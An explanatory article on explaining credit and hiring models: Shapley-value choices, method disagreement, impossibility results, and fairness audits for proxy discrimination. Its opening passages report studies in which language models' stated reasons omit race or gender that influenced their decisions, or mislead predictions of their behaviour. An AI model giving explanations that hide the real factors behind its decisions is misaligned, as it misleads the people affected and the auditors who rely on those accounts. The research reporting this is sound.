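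Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned demographic attributes much more often than the other models' did. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its responses to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The test counts this as citing the attribute, so it could miss a model that was influenced by race but whose responses called race irrelevant. Neither mentioning race nor omitting it shows whether race affected the decision.

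### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The results are more favourable when the test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned table rows about income, health, employment and bank marketing into short descriptions, and added a set of moral dilemmas. A second model saw a case, the first model's answer, and a similar case, which in the table data differed in at most two fields. It then predicted the first model's answer to the similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

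(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of the errors. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar design with human readers as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

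Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer, the score for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The differences for the other four families were smaller. They take the consistent advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. That seems right, but this knowledge adds only a few points to what another model's explanation provides.

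Some explanations made the predictions worse. For 7.7% of GPT-5.2's cases and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

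Explanations were least helpful on the moral dilemmas, averaging a score of 6%, compared with 43% on the diabetes data. Two open models also scored only 3% and 9% on questions about social stereotypes. But on the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. So the omissions may depend on the task, and a good result on medical or income data is weak evidence about hiring.

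Larger models did not give clearly better explanations. The smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) scored 11% and the largest (32 billion) scored 36%, but a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored highest, and the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Model size is therefore probably not the main reason for the poor results that AlMarri and colleagues found with small models. The two tests measure different things, so they don't show directly whether the gap between stated and actual effects has narrowed. The omission of race and gender persisted in the 2025 commercial models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so an auditor would need to repeat the swap tests on the lender's or employer's current model.

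## Why do different tools and settings give different answers?

Two analysts can explain the same refusal by the same model and name different fields as the main reason, even if neither has made a calculation error. They may have compared the applicant with different people, or made different assumptions about the fields they removed. Their methods may also measure different things. Random sampling adds further differences, which are the only ones that more computation removes.

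### The choice of reference

The refused applicant (0,0,0) scores 20. Her Shapley values depend on whom we compare her with.

| Reference | Its score | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), the best possible applicant | 100 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| (1,0,1), only just approved | 60 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
| (1,1,0), approved, outside the north | 90 | −40 | −30 | 0 |
| all eight kinds of applicant, averaged | 55 | −17.5 | −12.5 | −5 |

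Debt is the second biggest reason in the first row but isn't a reason in the second, because the just-approved applicant also has high debt. Shapley values divide up the difference between two cases, so a field gets zero if its value is the same in both.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) treat this as useful flexibility. A lender could pick a reference who is the same age as the applicant, and the explanation would then leave out age, which she can't change. But if the reference is (1,1,0), who also lives outside the north, the applicant's postcode gets zero, although it still lowers her score by 10 points. A lender who picked the reference after seeing the results could make any one field disappear from the explanation this way. The choice of reference also affects which reasons a US lender gives to the people it refuses.

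Averaging over many references avoids singling out one person, but Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the average may not correspond to anybody. In the loan model, the average score is 55, which no applicant can get. The last row of the table explains why the applicant scored 35 points below that average, but she probably wants to know why she fell 40 points short of approval.

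### Filling in the absent fields

To compute Shapley values, the software has to score the applicant with some of her fields treated as absent, and it needs values to put in their place. The interventional approach draws these values from the background rows without regard to the fields it keeps. The conditional approach draws them only from people who share the applicant's values on the fields it keeps. In symbols,

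interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

where x_S is the applicant's values for the fields in S, X_rest is the randomly drawn values for the other fields, and E is the average. The two agree if the fields are independent. If the fields are correlated, the conditional approach can give credit to a field that the model doesn't use.

Suppose the permanent job column always matches stable income, but the formula doesn't use it. With all 800 applicants as the reference, the interventional values are the same as before, and permanent job gets zero. Under the conditional approach, knowing that the applicant has no permanent job is as informative as knowing that her income is unstable, so whichever column comes first in an order gets all the credit. Each ends up with about −9.2. Debt's value also changes, from −12.5 to −11.7, although the formula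 is the same and debt is unrelated to the new column. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and warn that two fairness audits of the same model could get different numbers only because one includes a redundant field.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the interventional approach is correct. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so one should measure an input's effect by setting it to a value and leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages, and that attempts to "improve" it with better conditional estimates were making it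 worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise a practical objection to estimating conditional values directly from the training data. If nobody else has exactly the applicant's income, or exactly her debt, then keeping any one field leaves only the applicant to average over. The first field in each order then gets the whole gap, so all fields end up with equal shares. They also tried the conditional approach on a linear model of diabetes that used only three of the ten fields, and the other seven got non-zero attributions. Averaging over people with similar rather than identical values makes the results less erratic, but the results then depend on how similar the people have to be.

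The argument for the conditional approach is that the interventional one, like column shuffling, scores applicants who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values in risk management because interventional values could be implausibly large for highly correlated fields. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a "catch-22".

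Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on their two intended uses. For credit, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's fields by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a field's interventional value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, which is exactly the amount that setting the field to the average takes away.

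For biology, the researchers used gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group, and found more of the 40 genes with conditional values than with interventional ones. But the interventional results improved when they switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values had taken six hours.

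Interventional values are the better choice for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender's formula uses postcode. Conditional values can show that the output tracks a field left out of the formula, which matters if that field is race. But Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation can show this too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which separates a field's direct effect from its effect through other fields. The user has to supply at least a rough diagram of which fields influence which, and lenders and their critics may well disagree about it.

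Software users often choose between interventional and conditional methods without knowing it. Kumar and colleagues classify Kernel SHAP as interventional in practice and the original TreeSHAP as conditional, which explains why their results usually differ. But even TreeSHAP can't attribute any of a prediction to a field that none of the trees use.

### Sampling noise, neighbourhood width and retraining

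AlMarri and colleagues averaged over five background rows when they computed Shapley values for language models. Suppose we do the same for the applicant (0,0,0), drawing five of the 800 loan applicants at random and computing exact Shapley values against each. Income's true value is −17.5, but the estimate would typically be off by about 8 points. In about 23% of runs, debt would appear more important than income. With 100 rows, the typical error in income's value falls to 1.8 points. Fixing the software's random seed makes the numbers repeatable but no more accurate. A better check is to increase the sample until the values stop changing.

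In the loan model, the size of the income effect ranges from 30 to 40 points depending on how wide LIME's neighbourhood is. Each figure is correct for its width, so more sampling doesn't settle which width to use.

Retraining can also change an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when fields are highly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different fields. For example, one model may rely more on stable income and another more on permanent job. A complete ranking has to put one field above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so a ranking that does both is unfaithful to one of them. Reporting the two fields as tied avoids this, but leaves the ranking incomplete. For an auditor, reporting a tie between near-duplicate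 fields is usually more honest than reporting an order that could reverse after the next retraining.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that exact Shapley values can violate its requirement that explanations treat redundant fields consistently. They meet the paper's other three stability requirements only under restrictive conditions, such as the model being smooth. Boosted trees are not smooth, because their output jumps at every cut-off.

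### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered explanations to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

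The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- **Rank agreement** also requires each feature to have the same position.
- **Sign agreement** requires the same sign instead.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires both.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of any set of features the user cares about, such as salary and credit score.

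They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models trained on the COMPAS data (4,937 defendants, seven features), the German Credit data (1,000 applicants, 20 features), news articles and photographs. On a neural network for the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features high when the other ranked them low. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit and stronger still on the news articles, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers used large samples and checked that enlarging them hardly changed the results.

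The COMPAS results suggest that some methods disagree because they measure different things. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But methods from one pair disagreed strongly with methods from the other. The first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the second estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. For example, a feature with a value of zero can have a large gradient, but gradient times input always gives it a score of zero. These methods would disagree even on a linear model.

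Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure is a poor guide to how common disagreement is, because Krishna's team picked the examples to show various levels of it. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in only 7.0%.

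The participants' reasons for preferring one explanation over another were mostly general. A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. In another 23%, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and in 32% they said that one explanation matched their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide for an audit, because the user may not expect to find discrimination. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

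The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. That sample is too small to generalise from, but nothing in the study suggests that practitioners had a shared procedure.

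*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. Occlusion and gradient times input agree perfectly on the CV with "she" and "women's", and both miss the penalty.

### Is disagreement harmless once the question is fixed?

Two methods that measure different things don't contradict each other, so specifying what to measure should remove the conflict. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a doctoral thesis, similarly describes Shapley values and the smallest sets of features that are enough to produce a prediction as two equally valid ideas of a true explanation.

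For the loan model, hand calculation, permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP all give the same answer if we explain the score, use (1,1,1) as the reference and average over all orders. Any remaining difference would come from a bug or sampling error. Sarpong and Commey say the rule for filling in absent fields is often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley-based method, so an explanation can't be checked unless it states both this rule and the reference.

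The mathematics doesn't determine which question to ask. A lender and a refused applicant, for example, have opposing interests in the choice of reference. People also tend to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. Kumar and colleagues list what data scientists want to know, such as whether a model relies on a spurious correlation or has an inappropriate bias, and doubt that Shapley values directly show any of it. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

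### What attributions reveal about small changes

A refused applicant who sees a positive attribution for income may conclude that a higher income would raise her score further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that this inference can be no better than a guess when the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A complete, or efficient, method produces attributions that add up to the whole gap. When a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get on its own.

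Suppose the reference earns £20,000 and scores 50, and an otherwise identical applicant earns £40,000 and scores 70. In model A, the score rises by 1 point for every extra £1,000. In model B, it rises to 80 at £30,000 and then falls at the same rate. Income gets an attribution of +20 in both models, because completeness requires it. A small pay rise would raise the applicant's score in model A but lower it in model B, and the attribution doesn't show this difference.

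The proof generalises this example. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and construct a model that has both, by leaving the model alone near the applicant and bending it further away. It follows that for any test that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test has to distinguish models whose score rises with income from models whose score falls. If it identifies every falling model correctly at least 70% of the time, then it identifies some rising models correctly at most 30% of the time, which is no better than guessing "falls" 70% of the time without looking at the model.

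The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and some reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood. Second, the kind of model must be flexible enough to take the shapes the proof requires, as neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem therefore does not cover the loan model, which has three yes/no fields, or linear models, on which most attribution methods work well.

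The result also describes the worst case, which real models might not match. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. This is weaker evidence for LIME at its default settings, because the researchers sampled copies very close to each case, whereas the LIME library by default samples from the whole range of the training data.

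Gradients still reliably show the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can alter the feature and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many reruns this takes, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. For a single feature, their formula gives five random trials a 92% detection rate when testing whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten. An applicant who wants to know whether a pay rise would help is asking about one feature, so a few reruns give her a better answer than any Shapley value.

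### The formal critique of SHAP scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to SHAP even as a description of a decision already made. They use logic to define which features matter. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

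Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two yes/no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the case (1,1), feature 1 guarantees the output of 1 by itself, and changing feature 2 alone does nothing. But if all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Switching on feature 1 before feature 2 raises the average from 0.75 to 1, while switching it on after feature 2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel out, so feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0. Feature 2 gets 0.25.

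*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique from models with sudden jumps to models whose output can change only at a limited rate, and describes families of functions in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) blame the way SHAP averages over absent features, not Shapley's formula, so they keep the formula and replace the average with a value based on whether a set of features guarantees the output.

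Part of this critique is a disagreement about which question attribution should answer. The lender refuses applicant (1,0,0) despite his stable income. High debt and a postcode outside the north together guarantee refusal, so income is irrelevant by the logical definition. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and use all eight kinds of applicant as the reference, income gets +0.21, and debt and postcode get −0.29 each. It is reasonable to tell this applicant that his stable income counted in his favour but the other two fields outweighed it, though the critics would count the +0.21 as an error.

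The zero for feature 1 in the two-feature model is harder to defend, because many users would read it as proof that the feature had no influence. The papers show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in real credit or hiring models. An auditor can easily check any particular zero by changing the feature's value and rerunning the model. In this model, changing feature 1 from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5.

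## Does zero importance for race or sex mean a model does not discriminate?

A model can discriminate even if race or sex has zero importance. If a lender deletes race from its data, the model can't respond to race directly, and the interventional Shapley value of race is zero by definition. The lender may still refuse one racial group far more often than another if the remaining fields reveal applicants' race. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, call this indirect influence. Their example is redlining, in which the decision process explicitly excluded race but used zip codes, which are strongly linked to race where housing is segregated.

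### One refusal, two attributions

The lender's table has a column for group, but the loan model's formula doesn't use it. Among applicants with stable income and high debt, the model approves exactly those who live in the north. Suppose 100 such people apply from group A and 100 from group B, and that 80 of the A applicants and 30 of the B applicants live in the north. The approval rates are 80% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.375.

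A member of B lives in the south and is therefore refused. If we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and use all 200 applicants as the reference, the average output is 0.55 and his is 0. The attribution must divide this difference of −0.55 between group and postcode.

Interventional values fill in absent fields from randomly chosen applicants. Fixing his group leaves the average at 0.55 because the formula ignores group, and then fixing his postcode lowers it to 0. Reversing the order doesn't change either field's effect, so postcode gets the whole −0.55.

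Conditional values are calculated from averages over only the people who share the feature values already fixed. If we fix his group first, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.30, which is B's approval rate, and fixing his postcode then lowers it to 0. If we fix his postcode first, the average falls straight to 0, and fixing his group then changes nothing. Group therefore gets the average of −0.25 and 0, and postcode gets the average of −0.30 and −0.55.

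| Approach | Group | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Conditional | −0.125 | −0.425 | −0.55 |

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The interventional zero is relevant to disparate treatment. A swap test gives the same result, since changing this applicant's group from B to A would not get him the loan. But a model could use the group column for only some people, so an auditor would have to check other applicants before ruling out direct use.

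A non-zero interventional value for an input is evidence that the model uses that input directly. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick describe a man whom their model classified as likely to have been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. His race, age and gender had the most influence on this result. Race was one of the model's inputs, and the attribution showed that the model was using it.

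But the zero in the loan example would be the same whether the lender chose postcode to keep out members of B or had never thought about doing so. The loan model would fail the stricter standard in Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, under which a model treats groups equally only if its logic doesn't depend on group membership, directly or through proxies.

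The conditional value of −0.125 is relevant to disparate impact because it is non-zero only if B's approval rate differs from the average. It suggests that the decisions are correlated with group membership, but it is not evidence that the formula uses group membership.

Neither value measures the 50-percentage-point gap between the groups' approval rates. If 55% of each group lived in the north, the approval rates would be equal, but a refused southerner would still get interventional values of 0 and −0.55. The conditional value for group would correctly fall to zero. But in the original example, adding a school-district column that matched group exactly would shrink that value from −0.125 to −0.083 without changing any decision.

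An auditor should measure the gap by comparing approval rates. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the lender's justification and on whether the law in force covers disparate impact. The main US credit regulation no longer covers it.

### Why deleting the field rarely closes the gap

Datta and colleagues trained four types of model on each of two datasets, with and without gender as an input. They used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and a survey of young Americans to predict arrests. With gender as an input, the correlation between gender and the prediction was between 0.21 and 0.27. Deleting gender reduced its influence to zero in all eight cases, but changed the correlation by no more than 0.013.

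A model trained without the column for sex can recover much of the same information from marital status, occupation and working hours.

The result is similar if the developer keeps the column but trains the model to ignore it. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained an income model with a penalty on the influence of sex. The retrained model's output no longer depended on the sex column, yet it agreed with the original model on more than 98% of the test cases. The gap between men and women in the predicted probability of a high income fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the retrained model relied more on marital status and on a field that records a person's relationship to others in the household.

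*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found large gaps in outcomes between a marginalised subgroup, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and other loan applicants, even without any sensitive attributes as inputs. The study used 20,000 real applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months.

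| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The simplest model therefore approved members of the subgroup about two-thirds as often as other applicants, although anyone could read its weights and see that none applied to ethnicity. A higher default rate in the subgroup can't fully explain this gap, because even among applicants who repaid, the model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the subgroup.

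The neural network was more accurate and had a wider gap. It may have been better at combining fields that together reveal membership of the subgroup. Or it may only have been better at predicting default, which can widen a gap if default rates differ between groups. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the two ratios alone.

Alcarva reduced the gap with a modest loss of accuracy. Reweighing, which gives some combinations of group and outcome more weight during training, raised the impact ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when those predictions are accurate. It produced an impact ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Both methods require data on who belongs to the subgroup during training, so a lender that never collects this information can't use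 them.

ACPR (2026), the French financial supervisor, wrote in a discussion paper that the principle of non-discrimination is firmly established but harder to implement when decisions rest on statistical models. In November, the US Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Both kinds of record are obviously related to repayment, so a lender can't simply delete them as it could delete race.

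### When using the characteristic narrows the gap

A large attribution to race or sex doesn't prove that the model harms that group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of applicants from one group whose college grades are better than their letters of recommendation would suggest. Only an algorithm that takes race as an input can detect this pattern and raise its predictions for them.

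The loan model illustrates the same point. Suppose the lender finds that members of B repay equally well wherever they live, and gives those in the south 10 extra points. All 100 members of B now get loans, as do 80 members of A, so the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 20 and now favours B. For the southern member of B whom the lender previously refused, the interventional value of group rises from 0 to +0.30. An auditor who looked only at the size of this value would conclude that the model had become more discriminatory.

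In one sense the lender now discriminates, because it treats two southerners with the same finances differently. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online textbook chapter, notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to use race, so a rule like this could be illegal even though it narrows the gap. Reducing disparate impact can increase disparate treatment, and an attribution to the protected characteristic is mainly evidence about disparate treatment.

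Begley and colleagues found this pattern in a model they had corrected to remove the gap between men and women. Marital status and other fields still widened the gap, but the model used sex and household relationship to cancel their effect almost perfectly. The corrected model was fairer by their chosen measure partly because it used sex.

Proxies can also narrow gaps between groups. In Datta and colleagues' arrest model, drug history was correlated with race, but when they replaced each person's drug history with a random one, the racial gap in predictions grew by about 0.08. Deleting drug history because it was a proxy might therefore have made outcomes less equal. An auditor has to measure a field's effect on the gap, because its correlation with race doesn't show whether it widens or narrows the gap.

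### Quantitative input influence

To measure a field's effect on the gap, Datta and colleagues proposed quantitative input influence. It works like column shuffling, but it can measure the change in any quantity that the auditor chooses, not just the change in accuracy:

influence of field i = Q(actual applicants) − Q(applicants with field i replaced at random)

For a discrimination audit, Q is the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates. The auditor records each person's group separately, so people are still counted in their original groups when the auditor changes the group column.

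In the loan example, replacing each applicant's postcode with that of a randomly chosen applicant gives both groups an approval rate of 55%. The gap falls from 0.50 to 0, so the influence of postcode is 0.50. Replacing the group column changes nothing, so its influence is 0. The method identifies postcode as the source of the gap. Testing for correlation would flag every field associated with group, including fields that the model ignores.

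Datta and colleagues' main example is a moving company that screens applicants by their ability to lift heavy weights. Its hiring model also receives gender and approves 20% of the women. Randomising gender doesn't change how many women the company hires, but randomising lifting ability increases the number. The low rate for women therefore comes from lifting ability, and the company might have a business-necessity defence that it wouldn't have if the model used gender.

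On the census data, marital status contributed more to the gap between men and women than sex did. Randomising marital status narrowed the gap by about 0.09, compared with 0.07 for sex. Randomising household relationship widened the gap by about 0.09, which is surprising because that field includes "husband" and "wife". This may be partly because random replacement, like column shuffling, creates impossible people, such as husbands who have never married.

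The researchers evaluated 19,537 people with an income model. For more than half of them, replacing any single field did not change the prediction, so the researchers also replaced sets of fields together and used Shapley's formula to divide the joint effect among the fields.

The method requires a dataset that records each person's group and the ability to run the model on altered inputs. Its causal claims are only about the model, so it can show that postcode produces the gap in approvals, but not why fewer members of B live in the north. It also cannot determine whether using a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues give the example of standardised test scores, which are widely accepted in university admissions although they may be proxies for several protected characteristics.

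### Removing what other fields reveal

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing for disparate impact by measuring how well the other fields predict the protected group. In the loan example, guessing that every northerner belongs to A and every southerner to B would be wrong for 20% of A and 30% of B. That is an average error of 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that uses postcode could therefore produce a large gap between the groups, though the test doesn't show whether any particular model does.

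Adler and colleagues developed this idea into a test of a single model. They alter the other fields just enough to hide the protected characteristic, rerun the model without retraining it, and measure how much its accuracy falls:

indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the obscured data

For a numerical field such as income, they keep each person's rank within their own group but replace the value with one between the two groups' values at that rank. If the median income is £40,000 in group A and £30,000 in group B, the median earner in each group gets £35,000. For a category such as postcode, they change the recorded category of as few people as possible so that each category contains the same share of group A as of group B.

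In the loan example, the method would move 25 members of A from north to south and 25 members of B from south to north, so that 55% of each group lives in the north. The model would then reverse 50 of its 200 decisions. Adler and colleagues also measure the share of predictions that stay the same, which avoids penalising a model for its original errors. Here that share would be 75%, whereas shuffling the group column would leave it at 100%.

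Adler and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which three fields carried exactly the same information. A decision tree used only the first, so an earlier method based on random shuffling gave the other two no influence. When Adler and colleagues obscured any one of the three, the tree's accuracy fell to about 50%. They also compared the two methods on a decision tree that predicted income from the census data.

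| Field | Predictions unchanged after shuffling | Predictions unchanged after obscuring |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100% | 87% |
| Race | 100% | 92% |

The tree evidently made almost no direct use of the race or sex field, but information about sex in other fields affected about one prediction in eight.

For the moving company, Datta and colleagues' quantitative input influence gives gender zero influence because the model uses only lifting ability. Adler and colleagues' method would give gender a large indirect influence, because adjusting the lifting scores so that they no longer reveal gender would change the hiring decisions. Both results are correct. The first shows which input the model used, and the second shows how much the decisions depend on differences between men and women in that input. An auditor who reports only the second could make a legitimate job requirement look like prejudice.

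The method doesn't need a causal diagram, and an outside auditor can apply it to a model that runs on someone else's server. But it processes the other fields one at a time, so it can miss information that they carry only in combination. Suppose that half of group A has both of two qualifications and half has neither, while half of group B has only the first and half has only the second. Each qualification occurs in 50% of both groups, so the method would not change either column, even though the two together reveal everyone's group.

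### Dividing the gap with Shapley values

Shapley values can also divide the gap itself among the fields. For approval rates, Begley and colleagues' method amounts to calculating ordinary Shapley values for every applicant and comparing the group averages:

field i's share of the gap = average φᵢ in group A − average φᵢ in group B

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) traces this kind of comparison to a 2020 workshop paper by Lundberg. The shares add up to the whole gap because each applicant's Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and the overall average.

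| Approach | Group's share | Postcode's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Begley and colleagues point out that a developer can't hide unfairness from this method by suppressing one field's share, since the total will still equal the gap. In their retrained income model, the share for sex fell to zero, but the shares for marital status and household relationship rose. This is an advantage over ranking fields by importance, but the auditor could have calculated the total from the model's outputs alone. The method adds the division of that total among fields, and that division still depends on how the software fills in absent fields.

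The shares are useful for deciding which fields to investigate. In Begley and colleagues' original model, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other field and also contributed heavily to the gap. A developer could compare the two contributions when deciding whether it is legitimate to use marital status.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) reports each field's contribution separately for each group, because fields that account for the same share of the gap can need different remedies. If income raises the acceptance rate of both men and women, but raises it more for men, reducing its role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status instead helps men and harms women, reducing its role would narrow the gap by helping women at men's expense. The method also includes a statistical test of whether a field's contribution differs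 between the groups, so that an auditor doesn't mistake noise for bias.

On census income data, most versions of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' method found that age and working hours penalised women, while marital status penalised men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major source of the gap against women in the same dataset. Begley and colleagues fill in absent fields with values from other people, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues drop them. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, an auditor shouldn't treat a field's share of the gap as a fixed fact about the data.

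Comparing averages can also miss a gap in decisions if the auditor explains scores instead. In the example with two qualifications, suppose that each adds one point to the score and that the employer accepts only applicants with two points. The average score is 1 in both groups, and each qualification's average Shapley value is also the same in both, so every share is zero. But the employer accepts half of A and nobody in B. Explaining the decisions would reveal this gap and attribute half of it to each qualification. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves more generally that comparing one field's Shapley values at a time can't establish whether a model's output is independent of group. Outputs can differ between groups even if each field's Shapley values match, and differences in several fields can cancel out to give identical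 outputs.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* therefore proposes an "Equal Treatment Inspector", a second classifier that predicts each person's group from all their Shapley values together. In the qualifications example, it could predict every group correctly. In the postcode example, it would be right 75% of the time using interventional values, even though the group column's own value is always zero. Ferrara argues that such a test can expose a model that favours a group through one field and penalises it through another, leaving approval rates equal.

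The test is very sensitive, so a positive result is only limited evidence of discrimination. The moving company's model would fail it, because men and women differ in lifting ability and the Shapley values reflect this. Almost any useful field differs somewhat between groups, so with enough data most models would probably fail. The auditor would still have to decide which differences are justified.

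### Causes outside the model

The methods above can trace the gap to postcode but can't explain why the two groups live in different places. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a gap among features ignores possible causal relationships between them. It describes an alternative called FACTS, which divides the gap among causal paths from the protected characteristic to the decision. In the loan example, one path might run from group to postcode through discrimination by landlords, and another through where family members live.

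This could help a court or a lender decide how much of the gap is unjust, but the answer depends on whether the causal diagram is correct. Auditors usually can't tell from approval data alone whether landlords or family ties explain where people live. Two auditors with different diagrams could therefore divide the same gap differently, and they couldn't settle who was right by rerunning the model.

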